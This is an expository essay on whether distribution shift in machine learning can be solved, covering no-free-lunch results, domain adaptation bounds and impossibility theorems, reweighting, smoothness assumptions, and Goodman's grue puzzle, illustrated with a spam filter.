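# Whether distribution shift can be solved in principle, and what regularities in the world this requires

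## What distribution shift is and why some assumption is unavoidable

Distribution shift is a difference between the examples a machine-learning system learns from and the examples it meets later. It is usually studied in supervised learning, where a learner receives inputs with their correct labels and must learn to label new inputs correctly. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have already labelled "spam" or "fine". Learning theory treats these emails as independent random draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution D. Emails that arrive once the filter is running come from the test distribution D'. The labelling rule is the function that gives the correct label for each email. It can be noisy, because two people may receive the same advertisement and only one of them may want it.

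When D' equals D, the filter's new messages come from the same distribution as its training messages, and there is a good theory of how many examples it needs. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls success here in-distribution generalization and illustrates its limit with a translation system. A system that learns from United Nations documents and then translates new United Nations documents stays in distribution. It is out of distribution once ordinary users send it requests with different vocabulary and sentence lengths. Arjovsky calls the problem of generalizing out of distribution "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". That is correct, and the reason also shows where an assumption is needed.

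### Four ways the mail can change

In the simplest kind of shift, only the inputs change. Suppose the office moves into a new line of business and invoices grow from a fiftieth of its mail to a third, but the correct label for any given message stays the same. This is covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

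Label frequencies can change too. Suppose spam rises from 20% to 60% of all mail, while the spam still looks like the old spam and the ordinary mail like the old ordinary mail. This label shift changes the odds that any ambiguous message is spam. For example, a phrase might occur in 40% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail. Under the old proportions, a message with that phrase was equally likely to be spam or ordinary mail (8% of all mail each). Under the new ones, it is spam six times out of seven (24% of all mail against 4%). Label shift therefore also changes the labelling rule when that rule is noisy, even though nobody has changed their mind about any message.

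In concept shift, the messages stay the same but the right answers change. For example, the staff might decide that the supplier newsletters they used to welcome are now spam. A filter that reproduces their old answers perfectly would then be wrong about every newsletter.

Finally, D' may contain inputs that D could not produce. For example, the office's mail has always been in English, and then a message arrives in Portuguese. A distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce, and predicting on inputs outside D's support is called extrapolation.

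Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that D does not determine whether the labelling rule for the Portuguese messages is the old one or a new one. A distribution fixes the probability of each label given an input only where the distribution has some weight. Any label probabilities for the Portuguese messages are consistent with D, so the usual measure of concept shift, the average gap between the old rule and the new one over the test inputs, has no definite value. Chen and Xia instead pair test inputs with nearby training inputs and compare the labels within each pair. This measure is well defined, but the error bound they build on it covers only predictors whose outputs change at a limited rate as the input changes, and it is useful only where distance between inputs is meaningful. We can still describe a rule as unchanged outside the support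 of D if we assume a rule that covers every input, but this is an assumption about the world that no sample from D can test.

### The guarantee when nothing changes

A learner picks its rule from a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate rules fixed in advance. The important property of H is its flexibility, usually measured by its VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. For example, suppose H contains the rules of the form "spam if the message has more than t links". Any single message can be labeled either spam or fine, depending on t. But given two messages, no t labels the one with fewer links spam and the other fine, so H has VC dimension 1.

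Call a problem realizable if the true labelling rule belongs to H. For realizable problems, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate a theorem that Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in the 1980s. Let d be the VC dimension of H, ε the error one is willing to tolerate and δ the tolerable chance of an unlucky sample. Then it is enough to have

m ≥ (C · d / ε) · log(1/(δε))

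training examples, where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m examples will err on at most a fraction ε of further draws from D. The learner needs to know nothing about D itself.

The proof is short when H is finite, and only one step uses the assumption that D' equals D. Call a rule bad if its error is above ε. Because the training messages come from the same distribution that defines the error, a bad rule mislabels each message with probability above ε. It therefore labels m independent messages correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Summing over all the bad rules, the chance that any of them labels every message correctly is at most |H| · e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules in the class. That bound falls to δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For a thousand candidate rules, an error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure,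 231 messages are enough. For an infinite class, one can instead count the labellings that the rules produce on m messages. There are 2^m possible labellings, but the number that a class of VC dimension d produces grows only like the d-th power of m.

Distribution shift breaks the exposure step. A rule that errs on 5% of D' might err on 5% of D, on 0.5%, or on none of it. Aaronson and colleagues work out how much shift the theorem can tolerate. They take every set of inputs with probability at least ε under D', divide its probability under D by its probability under D', and define ρ as the lowest value that this ratio approaches. Each training example then exposes a bad rule with probability at least ερ, and the earlier proof works with ερ in place of ε. If ρ is 0.1, the required sample grows from 231 messages to 2,303, which is still feasible. But if D' puts even a fraction ε of its weight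 on inputs to which D gives probability zero, ρ is zero and no sample is large enough. Aaronson and colleagues concede that most of the cases people care about are like this.

### Eight messages, five of them seen

In a simplified version of the spam problem, each message has three yes-or-no features: whether it has a link, whether the sender is unknown, and whether it has an attachment. There are eight possible messages, and the filter has seen five of them. Four have no attachment, and the fifth has an attachment but no link and a known sender. Of these five, only the message with both a link and an unknown sender was spam.

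One obvious rule, "spam if there is a link and the sender is unknown", fits the five messages the filter has seen. Another rule also fits them but gives the opposite answer on the three unseen messages. Each unseen message could be spam or not, so eight labellings of the three are compatible with what the filter has seen.

| Attachment and link | Attachment and unknown sender | All three features | Errors of the obvious rule | Errors of the contrary rule |
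|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | fine | fine | 1 | 2 |
| fine | fine | spam | 0 | 3 |
| fine | spam | fine | 2 | 1 |
| fine | spam | spam | 1 | 2 |
| spam | fine | fine | 2 | 1 |
| spam | fine | spam | 1 | 2 |
| spam | spam | fine | 3 | 0 |
| spam | spam | spam | 2 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 12, an average of 1.5 errors on three messages. Any other way of filling in the three answers gives the same total, because each guess is right in four of the eight rows and wrong in the other four. Averaged over the possibilities, a careful method, a perverse one and coin flipping do equally well. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, general versions of which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with bowls of oatmeal instead of emails.

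Another version of the theorem does not rely on averaging. For every learning algorithm, and every training set size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors but the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of one-eighth or more. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized this result so that a computer could check it, so its correctness is not in dispute. People still disagree about how important it is.

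Spam filters do work, and if only eight messages are possible, they work because the filter soon sees them all. If the eight are equally likely, the next message after 30 training examples has a (7/8)^30 chance of being new, which is under 2%, so bad guesses on new messages add little to the expected error. Wolpert suggested that the positive results of learning theory depend on this kind of repetition. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that repetition cannot be the general explanation. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million training examples, the expected error over all inputs differs from the expected error over unseen inputs by less than about one part in a million. The guarantee still holds in this case, even though almost every message is new to the filter.

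That is possible for two reasons. First, a class of finite VC dimension cannot produce every labelling of a large enough set of messages, so the labels on some messages restrict the labels available for others. Second, when D' equals D, the same random process produces the training and test messages. Any test message could as easily have appeared in training, so a rule that does badly on the test messages would very probably have done badly in training too.

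Shift removes the accident. Let D produce only the five messages that the filter has seen, and let D' produce only the other three. Give the learner a hypothesis class with just two members, the obvious rule and the contrary one. Its VC dimension is 1, the smallest a class with any choice in it can have, and the problem is realizable whichever rule is true. Yet an endless supply of training messages leaves both rules standing. If the learner settles on one, there is a possible world in which it gets every test message wrong, and if it tosses a coin it can expect to get half of them wrong. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) contains the same predicament with pictures: the training data may leave it open whether the task is to tell 0 from 1 or red from blue. (Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue" turns on a pair of hypotheses like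 this.)

So a small hypothesis class is no protection by itself. Something has to connect the inputs that D covers with those that D' covers. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) start from this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* and ask which assumptions about the relation between the two distributions are needed.

### Replies to the no-free-lunch argument

Critics of the theorem mostly object to the averaging. Weighting the eight rows of the table equally assumes that the five known labels carry no information about the other three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this assumption unmotivated, because it builds in the conclusion that learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that anyone who favours a different weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply, I think rightly, that anyone who proposes a weighting must justify it, including the equal one. They still accept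 the weaker result that, for every method mapping data alone to a rule, there is some situation in which it does badly while another method does well.

They propose that many standard learning methods take a second input besides the data. Empirical risk minimization, which chooses the rule with the fewest training errors, also needs a hypothesis class, the set of rules to choose from. For a finite class H, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln|H|/(2n)) after n examples. With a thousand rules and ten thousand examples, that is just under two percentage points. If a method instead chooses the rule with the *most* training errors, its expected error is within the same bound of the worst rule's. Minimizing training errors is therefore better than maximizing them, relative to any given class. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because when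 labels are random, the best and worst rules in the class both err about half the time.

This reply is a convincing defence of ordinary machine learning, but it does not carry over to shift. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say explicitly that the guarantee depends on independent draws from one distribution, and that it extends to somewhat weaker conditions of constancy "but not much beyond". The reply also fails to address the two-rule example, which used no averaging. That example needed only two rules that agree on D and disagree on D', and such a pair is no less possible in a friendly universe than in a random one.

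A guarantee relative to a class does not justify the class itself. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that there can be a justification relative to a model, but no absolute justification for any model. This is where David Hume's problem of induction arises. Hume asked what grounds anyone has for expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic provides none, since the resemblance could stop without contradiction. Past success provides none either, since relying on it already assumes the resemblance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch results as a mathematical form of the point about logic. They also discuss a reply by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that Hume conflated two claims: that every inductive inference needs some assumption, and that there is a single assumption which every inductive inference needs. Only the first is plausible. This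 does not end the regress, because each local assumption needs its own support, but it lets us ask which regularity would let a learner succeed despite a given shift, and whether there is evidence for that regularity. A regularity here is a constraint on the labelling rule or on the process that generates the data, and it must hold both inside and outside D.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, answer the theorem with evidence about the world. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. The chance that a random string has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself is at most 2^(−19), about two in a million. They use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random and the dataset is large enough,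 no model of bounded size predicts them appreciably better than guessing.

Unlike random labels, real labels can often be compressed. A trained classifier can be used to compress them, because a label to which it gives high probability takes few bits to record. Goldblum and colleagues added up the bits for the labels, the compressed model and the decoding program, and compared the total with the bits needed to write the labels out directly. The total was much smaller for most of their tables of data and for the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the image labels were random. They also turned tables of data unrelated to images, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks still learned well enough for a bound based on compression to account for most of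 their performance. Much of the world's data seems to share the structure that these networks favour.

This is the stronger of the two replies, because it offers a reason to think the rows of the table are not equally likely. But it does not cover distribution shift either. Goldblum and colleagues' bounds compare error on a training sample with error on the distribution that produced it, and they distinguish the existence of unlearnable problems from failure on out-of-distribution samples. Compressible labels on D show that the labelling rule is orderly on the inputs observed. To extend this to D', one must also assume that the same order continues there and that the learner has found the right order. The second assumption is needed because the obvious spam rule and its contrary both have short descriptions.

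### What would count as solving it

People who disagree about whether distribution shift can be solved often mean different things by "solved". The most ambitious meaning is low error on every possible D'. The two-rule example shows that this is impossible for any hypothesis class containing two rules that agree wherever D has weight and disagree somewhere else. Some classes contain no such pair. For example, if the right answers lie exactly on a straight line, two noiseless points determine the line everywhere, so D' can be any distribution. The difficulty is then justifying the assumption that the right answers lie on a line.

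A more modest aim is low error on a stated family of test distributions. Arjovsky scores a predictor by its worst case, the largest error it has on any D' in the family. For the spam filter, the family might be all mailboxes that have the same labelling rule but different shares of invoices. Scoring by the average instead would require a probability for each member of the family, and Arjovsky doubts that people can often write such probabilities down. But the worst case can hide differences between predictors. If no filter gets below 30% error on one mailbox, two filters whose largest error is 30% on that mailbox get the same score, even if one is far better on all the others. The usefulness of the result also depends on how well the family is chosen, and somebody has to choose it before D' arrives.

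One can also require low error only on the inputs the learner chooses to answer. Declining to answer is called abstention. For example, a filter that can pass messages to a person doesn't have to guess about those in Portuguese. This goal needs a second condition, because a filter that refuses every message never errs. A sensible condition is that refusals stay rare when D' is close to D.

The remaining possibility is that feedback continues. After the filter labels each message, somebody tells it the right answer, and we count the total number of mistakes it makes over its lifetime. In the eight-message world, a filter that remembers corrections can make at most three more mistakes, whatever order the messages come in. A similar bound holds for larger classes. Suppose one of a thousand candidate rules is exactly right, and the filter always votes with the majority of the rules that no correction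 has yet refuted. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the filter can make at most nine mistakes. This bound doesn't depend on D or D'. However, it doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen or how much harm each will do, and it no longer applies if corrections stop on the day the mail changes.

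## Two interleaved sets of points: why an unchanged labelling rule is not enough

Under covariate shift, the mail changes but every message keeps its correct label. This does not guarantee that a learner can succeed, even when the new messages look much like the old ones, or when some simple rule does well on both. An example with twelve points on a line shows why.

Unlike the filter in the previous section, the learner here receives unlabelled inputs from D' as well as labelled examples from D. For example, a company moving its spam filter to a new office could collect the new office's mail without paying anybody to label it. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation.

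### A bound with three terms

The standard guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every rule h in a hypothesis class H,

err_D'(h) ≤ err_D(h) + ½ · dist_H(D, D') + λ

The training error err_D(h) is the probability that h mislabels a fresh draw from D. A learner can estimate it from labelled examples and try to make it small.

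The distance dist_H(D, D'), usually called the HΔH-divergence, compares the two input distributions using only the rules in H. For any two rules in H, we can calculate how often they disagree on inputs from D and how often they disagree on inputs from D'. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two frequencies across all pairs of rules in H. A more obvious measure would compare the probabilities of every possible set of inputs, but nobody can estimate that reliably from finite samples, and it includes differences that could never affect a rule in H.

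We can estimate dist_H without labels by mixing the two sets of inputs and looking for the pair of rules whose disagreements best separate old inputs from new. With m inputs from each distribution, a class of VC dimension d and a probability of failure δ, the bound adds a margin of 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) for sampling error. For d = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.19 when m is ten thousand and 0.023 when m is a million.

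The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error of any rule in H, where a rule's joint error is its error on D plus its error on D'. If λ is small, at least one rule in H works well on both D and D'. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that measuring λ usually requires some labelled test data. The learner has none, so in practice somebody has to assume that λ is small.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a test input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the frequency of disagreement on D'. That frequency differs from the frequency of disagreement on D by at most half the distance. On D, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most as often as the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

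This argument does not assume covariate shift. The labelling rule may even change, as long as some rule in H predicts well under both versions. We can therefore ask whether assuming covariate shift could replace one of the other terms.

### Twelve points on a line

Ben David and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorems, answer with an example. Twelve evenly spaced points lie on a line, numbered 0 to 11 from the left. Points from D are drawn at random from the six odd-numbered points, which are all labelled 0. Points from D' are drawn at random from the six even-numbered points, which are all labelled 1. H contains the threshold rules, each of which labels everything left of some position t as 1 and everything else as 0.

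Covariate shift holds because a single labelling rule, "1 on even points, 0 on odd points", is correct for both distributions, and only the distribution of inputs differs. Each distribution is also trivial to fit by itself, since a threshold at the far left fits D perfectly and one at the far right fits D' perfectly.

The two distributions look alike to H as well. Two threshold rules disagree on exactly the points that lie between their thresholds. Any such run of neighbouring points alternates between odd and even, so it contains at most one more of one kind than of the other. The frequencies of disagreement therefore differ by at most 1/6, and the distance is 1/3. (Measured over all possible sets of inputs, the distance would be 2, the largest value it can have, because D and D' have no point in common.)

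With the threshold at the far left, the rule classifies every training point correctly and every test point incorrectly, so the joint error is 1. Moving the threshold rightward past point 0 corrects one test point, which lowers the joint error to 5/6. Moving it past point 1 misclassifies one training point, which raises the joint error back to 1. This alternation continues to the end of the line, so the minimum joint error, λ, is 5/6.

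With N points of each kind, the same counting gives a distance of 2/N and a λ of 1 − 1/N. (Ben David and colleagues print slightly different constants, expressed in the spacing between points, but the conclusion is the same.) With a thousand points of each kind, λ is 0.999 and the distance is 0.002, far below the sampling margin for even a million unlabelled inputs. A learner that compares old and new inputs through threshold rules will therefore detect no meaningful difference. If it then chooses the rule that labels everything 0, which makes no training errors, it gets every test point wrong. The bound on that rule's test error is 0 + 1/N + (1 − 1/N) = 1, which matches the actual error but is no help, because no error rate can exceed 1.

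An obvious objection is that D gives the test points zero probability. Many versions of covariate shift rule this out by requiring D to give some probability to anything that can occur under D'. Ben David and colleagues reply that one can give every test point a tiny probability under D without changing the outcome. This is true for any fixed sample size. If the test points have total probability η under D, a training sample of size m misses all of them with probability at least 1 − mη, so one can choose η small enough to make the learner fail. Once η is fixed, however, the task is possible with a very large training sample, because the learner will eventually see the test points and their labels.

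### The impossibility theorems

The theorems apply to every learner that has no labelled test data, whatever rules it can output. They therefore also rule out solving the problem with a learner that is more flexible than a threshold rule and looks for the alternation in the unlabelled test inputs.

One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small distance together do not guarantee a low test error. Let H be a class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs; if there are infinitely many inputs, any finite VC dimension will do. Then for every ε > 0 there are a labelled training distribution D and a distribution of test inputs D', at most ε apart, on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sizes of the labelled and unlabelled samples, some labelling rule satisfies covariate shift but gives the learner a test error of at least 1/2 with probability at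 least 1/2.

The proof uses the interleaved points and two possible worlds. The odd points have label 0 in both worlds, while the even points have label 1 in the "ones" world and label 0 in the "zeros" world. Covariate shift holds in each world, and the learner receives samples from the same distributions in both. Whatever rule the learner outputs, it mislabels each test point in exactly one of the two worlds, so its test errors in the two worlds add up to 1. For any pair of samples, its test error is therefore at least 1/2 in at least one world. So in one of the worlds this happens with probability at least 1/2, and the labelling rule in that world proves the theorem.

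The companion theorem assumes a small joint error, λ ≤ ε, instead of a small distance, and reaches the same conclusion. It requires that, within some set of inputs, the regions that the rules in H label 1 are nested inside one another and number more than two. Threshold rules satisfy this condition.

For the proof, let the inputs run from 0 to 1. The training distribution D spreads its weight evenly, and its labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 from 0.9 to 1. The test distribution D' has all its weight between 0.9 and 1. In that interval, both distributions use points on a fine grid, with D on the odd points and D' on the even ones. Since they share no points there, the test points can have either label without violating covariate shift.

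If the test labels are all 1, the threshold at 1 makes no test errors and errs on 20% of D. If they are all 0, the threshold at 0.7 makes no test errors and errs on 10% of D. So λ is at most 0.2, and shrinking the intervals brings it as close to zero as one likes. But the learner cannot tell which case it is in, and its test errors in the two cases again add up to 1. The problem is the large distance between D and D'. The last tenth of the line has a tenth of the weight of D and all the weight of D', so half the distance is 0.9.

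A small distance and a small λ together do suffice, by the bound. Ben David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, since it cannot replace either of the other assumptions and adds nothing when both hold. They also give a reason that doesn't depend on the grid example. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples, so almost any combination of training and test labels is consistent with one unchanged rule. For example, two offices whose staff disagree completely about newsletters could still be following the same rule, as long as they never receive exactly the same newsletter.

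Nobody expects the right label to flip at every step along a line. But rejecting the "ones" world for that reason requires a further assumption, either that neighbouring inputs usually share a label or that one simple rule works for both distributions. That assumption may well be true, but it is not part of covariate shift, and without it there is no reason to reject the "ones" world.

The result also limits a popular family of methods that represent the inputs so that training and test data are hard to tell apart. In the adversarial version, one part of the system is trained to predict which distribution an input came from, while another is trained to adjust the representation so that the prediction fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such alignment cannot create labels where the training data have none, or make the test error small if even the best single classifier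 for both distributions is bad. Threshold rules can barely separate the two interleaved sets, so by that measure the sets are nearly perfectly aligned before any of these methods is applied.

### Reweighting the training sample

Another response to covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. If invoices are a fiftieth of the old mail and a third of the new, each invoice in the training sample should count about 17 times as much as before. When the labelling rule is unchanged and the ratio of the new probability to the old is finite and known for every input, the weighted training error equals the test error on average. This method is called importance weighting, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes it as widely adopted.

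The ratios are usually unknown, so the learner has to choose weights by comparing samples. Ben David and colleagues study a version that Yishay Mansour and colleagues proposed in 2009, which chooses weights that bring the training inputs as close as possible to the test inputs, as measured by dist_H. They try it on the same line from 0 to 1 used in the companion theorem.

Without weights, the best threshold for the training sample is 0.7, which errs only on the last tenth. Weighting gives nearly all the influence to the training examples in the last tenth, because the test inputs are there. Those examples have the label 1, so the learner moves its threshold to 1.

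| Method | Test error if the test points are all 1 | Test error if they are all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, threshold at 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Weights, threshold at 1 | 0% | 100% |

These are the errors the two methods approach as the samples grow. The learner receives the same data in both columns, so it cannot determine from the data whether to reweight.

In the simplest version of the example, the right-hand column violates the covariate shift assumption, because training and test inputs in the last tenth overlap and have opposite labels. That makes it an unfair test of a method designed for covariate shift. The interleaved grid fixes this by using the same labelling rule for both distributions, but the method still fails. It uses training points as substitutes for nearby test points, which have the opposite label in this world. It relies on the same untested substitution when it succeeds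 in the left-hand column.

### What restores learning, and at what price

Training error does limit test error if no input is much less likely under D than under D'. The weight ratio C measures this. It is the ρ of Aaronson and colleagues taken over single inputs, which is the lowest value of an input's probability under D divided by its probability under D'. Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that the test error of any rule is then at most its training error divided by C. With C = 1/2, a rule that errs on 1% of D errs on at most 2% of D'. A learner whose class contains a perfect rule for D therefore needs only a larger training sample. But if the best available rule errs on 30% of D, the guarantee is only that it errs on at most 60% of D', which is a worse bound than the 50% error expected from labelling by coin flip.

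Suppose instead that the learner knows a class with a perfect rule for D', but not for D. This sounds more useful, since D' is what counts. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that it can be nearly worthless. Let the class contain just two rules, "everything is 0" and "everything is 1", and suppose that one of them is exactly right on D'. Let C be at least 1/2. The distance dist_H is zero, because the two rules disagree everywhere under both distributions. Even so, no learner can guarantee a test error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for ε + δ below 1/2, if its labelled and unlabelled samples together contain fewer than

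√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Half of the |X| possible messages are spam, D is uniform over all of them, and D' is uniform over one half, which is either all the spam or all the ordinary mail. The learner does not know in advance which messages are spam. It sees labelled old messages and unlabelled new ones, and must find out whether the new ones are spam. A single labelled new message would be enough to tell. Without one, if the halves follow no pattern, the only strong evidence is a message that appears in both samples. The chance that a given old message matches a given new one is 1/|X|, so the learner needs about |X| pairs, which two samples of size √|X| provide. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the theorem requires about 812,000 messages for 40 yes-or-no features and more than 10^44 for 300.

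I find this the most telling of the negative results because its assumptions are so favourable to the learner. The labelling rule is unchanged, the supports overlap substantially, and one of only two simple rules is perfect on D'. But the learner lacks a connection between one message and another.

Smoothness can provide the connection. Suppose that each input is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1, and that the label can change only at a limited rate L as the input moves (the Lipschitz condition). Real labels rarely satisfy this strictly, so Ben-David's version allows a small fraction of inputs to lie close to a change of label. It amounts to assuming that the boundaries between labels run through thinly populated regions. The learner can then give each test input the label of the nearest training input. Under covariate shift and a weight ratio of at least C, the expected test error from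 m training examples is at most twice the lowest achievable test error, plus the fraction of inputs that violate the limit L, plus

(4L√k / C) · m^(−1/(k+1))

No test data are needed, labelled or unlabelled, but the number of training examples required grows exponentially with the number of features. Halving the last term takes 8 times as many examples with 2 features and 2,048 times as many with 10. A better algorithm could not avoid exponential growth altogether, because Ben-David and Urner's lower bound has a version for smooth labels that replaces the number of possible inputs with (L + 1)^k, where k is the number of features.

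The covariate shift assumption is no longer redundant here. Nearest-neighbour prediction works because a nearby training label is evidence about a test label, which it would not be if the labelling rule had changed between the two distributions. I would therefore narrow Ben David and colleagues' verdict to say that an unchanged rule is irrelevant until something relates the labels of different inputs, and then it matters a great deal.

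Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the data needed can be unlabelled. Their algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards every training example whose box contains no test input, and picks the rule in H that best fits the rest. It requires the labels to be constant within a certain margin around each test input, a rule in H that respects the same margin, and training data that are not too sparse where the test inputs lie. The number of labelled examples needed is then roughly what ordinary learning theory requires for H. The unlabelled sample grows with the number of boxes, which for a margin of 0.1 is 225 with 2 features and about 10^15 with 10. Unlabelled mail is easy to collect, but collecting it on the scale needed for 10 features would be impractical.

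More recent theory replaces the worst-case ratio with a finer measure. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) covers the prediction of a smooth numerical quantity and measures how much of D' falls where the density of D is low. The measure is based on the average, over test inputs, of the training density raised to a negative power −γ, and it is the largest γ for which this average stays finite. If this γ is large enough, the error falls at the same rate as it would without any shift; otherwise, it falls more slowly. With one feature and a quantity that changes at a limited rate, cutting the squared error tenfold normally takes about 32 times as much data. When the largest γ is 1/3, it takes about a thousand times as much (ignoring logarithmic factors). One can therefore calculate how much the shift slows learning, but D must still give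 some density to the places where D' has weight.

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, drop even that requirement. They assume that some way of representing the inputs, out of a known collection, brings every test input close to training inputs with the same correct label. Suppose that the inputs are points in a plane and that the candidate representations keep only the horizontal or only the vertical coordinate. If the horizontal coordinate predicts the training labels badly, the training data alone rule it out. If both coordinates predict them well, unlabelled test inputs may still decide the question, because only one coordinate may place the test inputs near the training ones. And if both pass that check while implying different labels, the learner needs some labelled test data. Existence of a good representation is therefore not enough, and the learner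 must also have the means to identify it. (A later section takes up a related idea, relationships that hold across several training environments.)

A few labelled test examples help a great deal with all of these problems. Ben-David and colleagues, in the paper that proved the bound, analyse a learner that minimizes α times its error on labelled test examples plus (1 − α) times its error on training examples. Ignoring sampling error, this weighted sum differs from the true test error by at most (1 − α) times the sum of half the distance and λ. Raising α reduces the error that the training data can introduce, but makes the learner rely more on a smaller sample. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate weights did better than using only one source of data or weighting every example equally.

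### Averaging over tasks instead of fearing the worst

All the impossibility results so far are worst-case results, in which an adversary chooses the labelling rule after seeing the learner. Real labelling rules may not be so unfavourable. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) instead starts from a probability distribution over tasks. Each task consists of a training distribution, a test distribution and a labelling rule. The learner knows the distribution over tasks but not which task it has drawn, and it is scored by its average test error.

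After seeing its samples, the best possible learner updates the probabilities of the candidate labelling rules and gives each test input the label with the higher total probability. Dong and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty posterior target label uncertainty. It is the entropy of the label, averaged over the test inputs, and for two labels it ranges from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (an even chance). If U is this uncertainty and e is the error of the best possible learner on the given samples, then with two labels every learner has an expected error of at least U²/4 + e².

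One of their examples again uses thresholds on a line. The true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the test inputs are spread evenly over the same range. If the training inputs all lie outside that range, they give no information about where the threshold is. The best learner guesses the middle and errs on 25% of test inputs on average. If the training inputs also cover all of that range except the part between −½ and ½, the average error drops to about 6%. For a threshold at 0, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits in the harder case and 0.36 bits in the easier one. The transfer exponent, an earlier measure of difficulty based on how training error limits test error, is infinite in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

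The approach can also show that a task is easy even when the distance between the distributions is large. In another example, the training inputs lie along one vertical line segment and the test inputs along a parallel one. The learner knows that the boundary between the labels always passes through the midpoints of both segments. A labelled training point shows which side is which, and the unlabelled test inputs show where the midpoint of their segment is. The distance is at its maximum, yet with enough data the best learner makes no errors. This is possible because the learner knows of a link between the location of the test inputs and the labelling rule. Neither the distance nor λ takes this link into account.

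The same calculation, applied to the interleaved points, gives the impossibility theorem as a special case. If the "ones" world and the "zeros" world are equally likely, each test label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the lower bound on the error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, the error of a coin toss. If the "zeros" world is 99% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits, and a learner that answers 0 everywhere has an expected error of 1%.

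So averaging can turn an impossible problem into an easy one, but someone has to choose the 99% figure. Dong and colleagues admit that practitioners often cannot specify the distribution over tasks precisely. One might defend such a figure on grounds of simplicity, for instance by favouring rules that depend on few features. The figure cannot come from the data, because both worlds produce the same training examples and unlabelled test inputs with the same probabilities. A learner that starts 99% confident in the "zeros" world will still be exactly 99% confident after a billion examples, whichever world it is in.

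## Green, grue and a red pixel: rules that depend on few features

Most people would favour the "zeros" world, where every point has the same label, because it is simpler. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to distrust such arguments in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955): a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to state it.

Goodman's example concerns emeralds. Pick some future date t. A thing is grue if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green, so every one of them was also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two generalizations disagree about every emerald that first comes to light after t. (No stone has to change colour for the second to be true. The stones still in the ground at t only have to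 be blue.)

If D produces the emeralds examined before t and D' produces the later ones, green and grue are another pair of rules that agree wherever D has weight and disagree elsewhere. Norton (2004) points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that this was already familiar in 1955, since Hume had observed that a pattern can continue in many ways. Goodman's new contribution was his answer to the natural objection that grue is not a genuine property because its definition mentions a date.

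Goodman defined a companion property, bleen, which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define our colours. They would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The two pairs of definitions have the same form. To that speaker, "All emeralds are green" is the contrived hypothesis, since it says that emeralds are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. A method of inference that uses only the form of statements therefore gives no reason to choose one hypothesis over the other.

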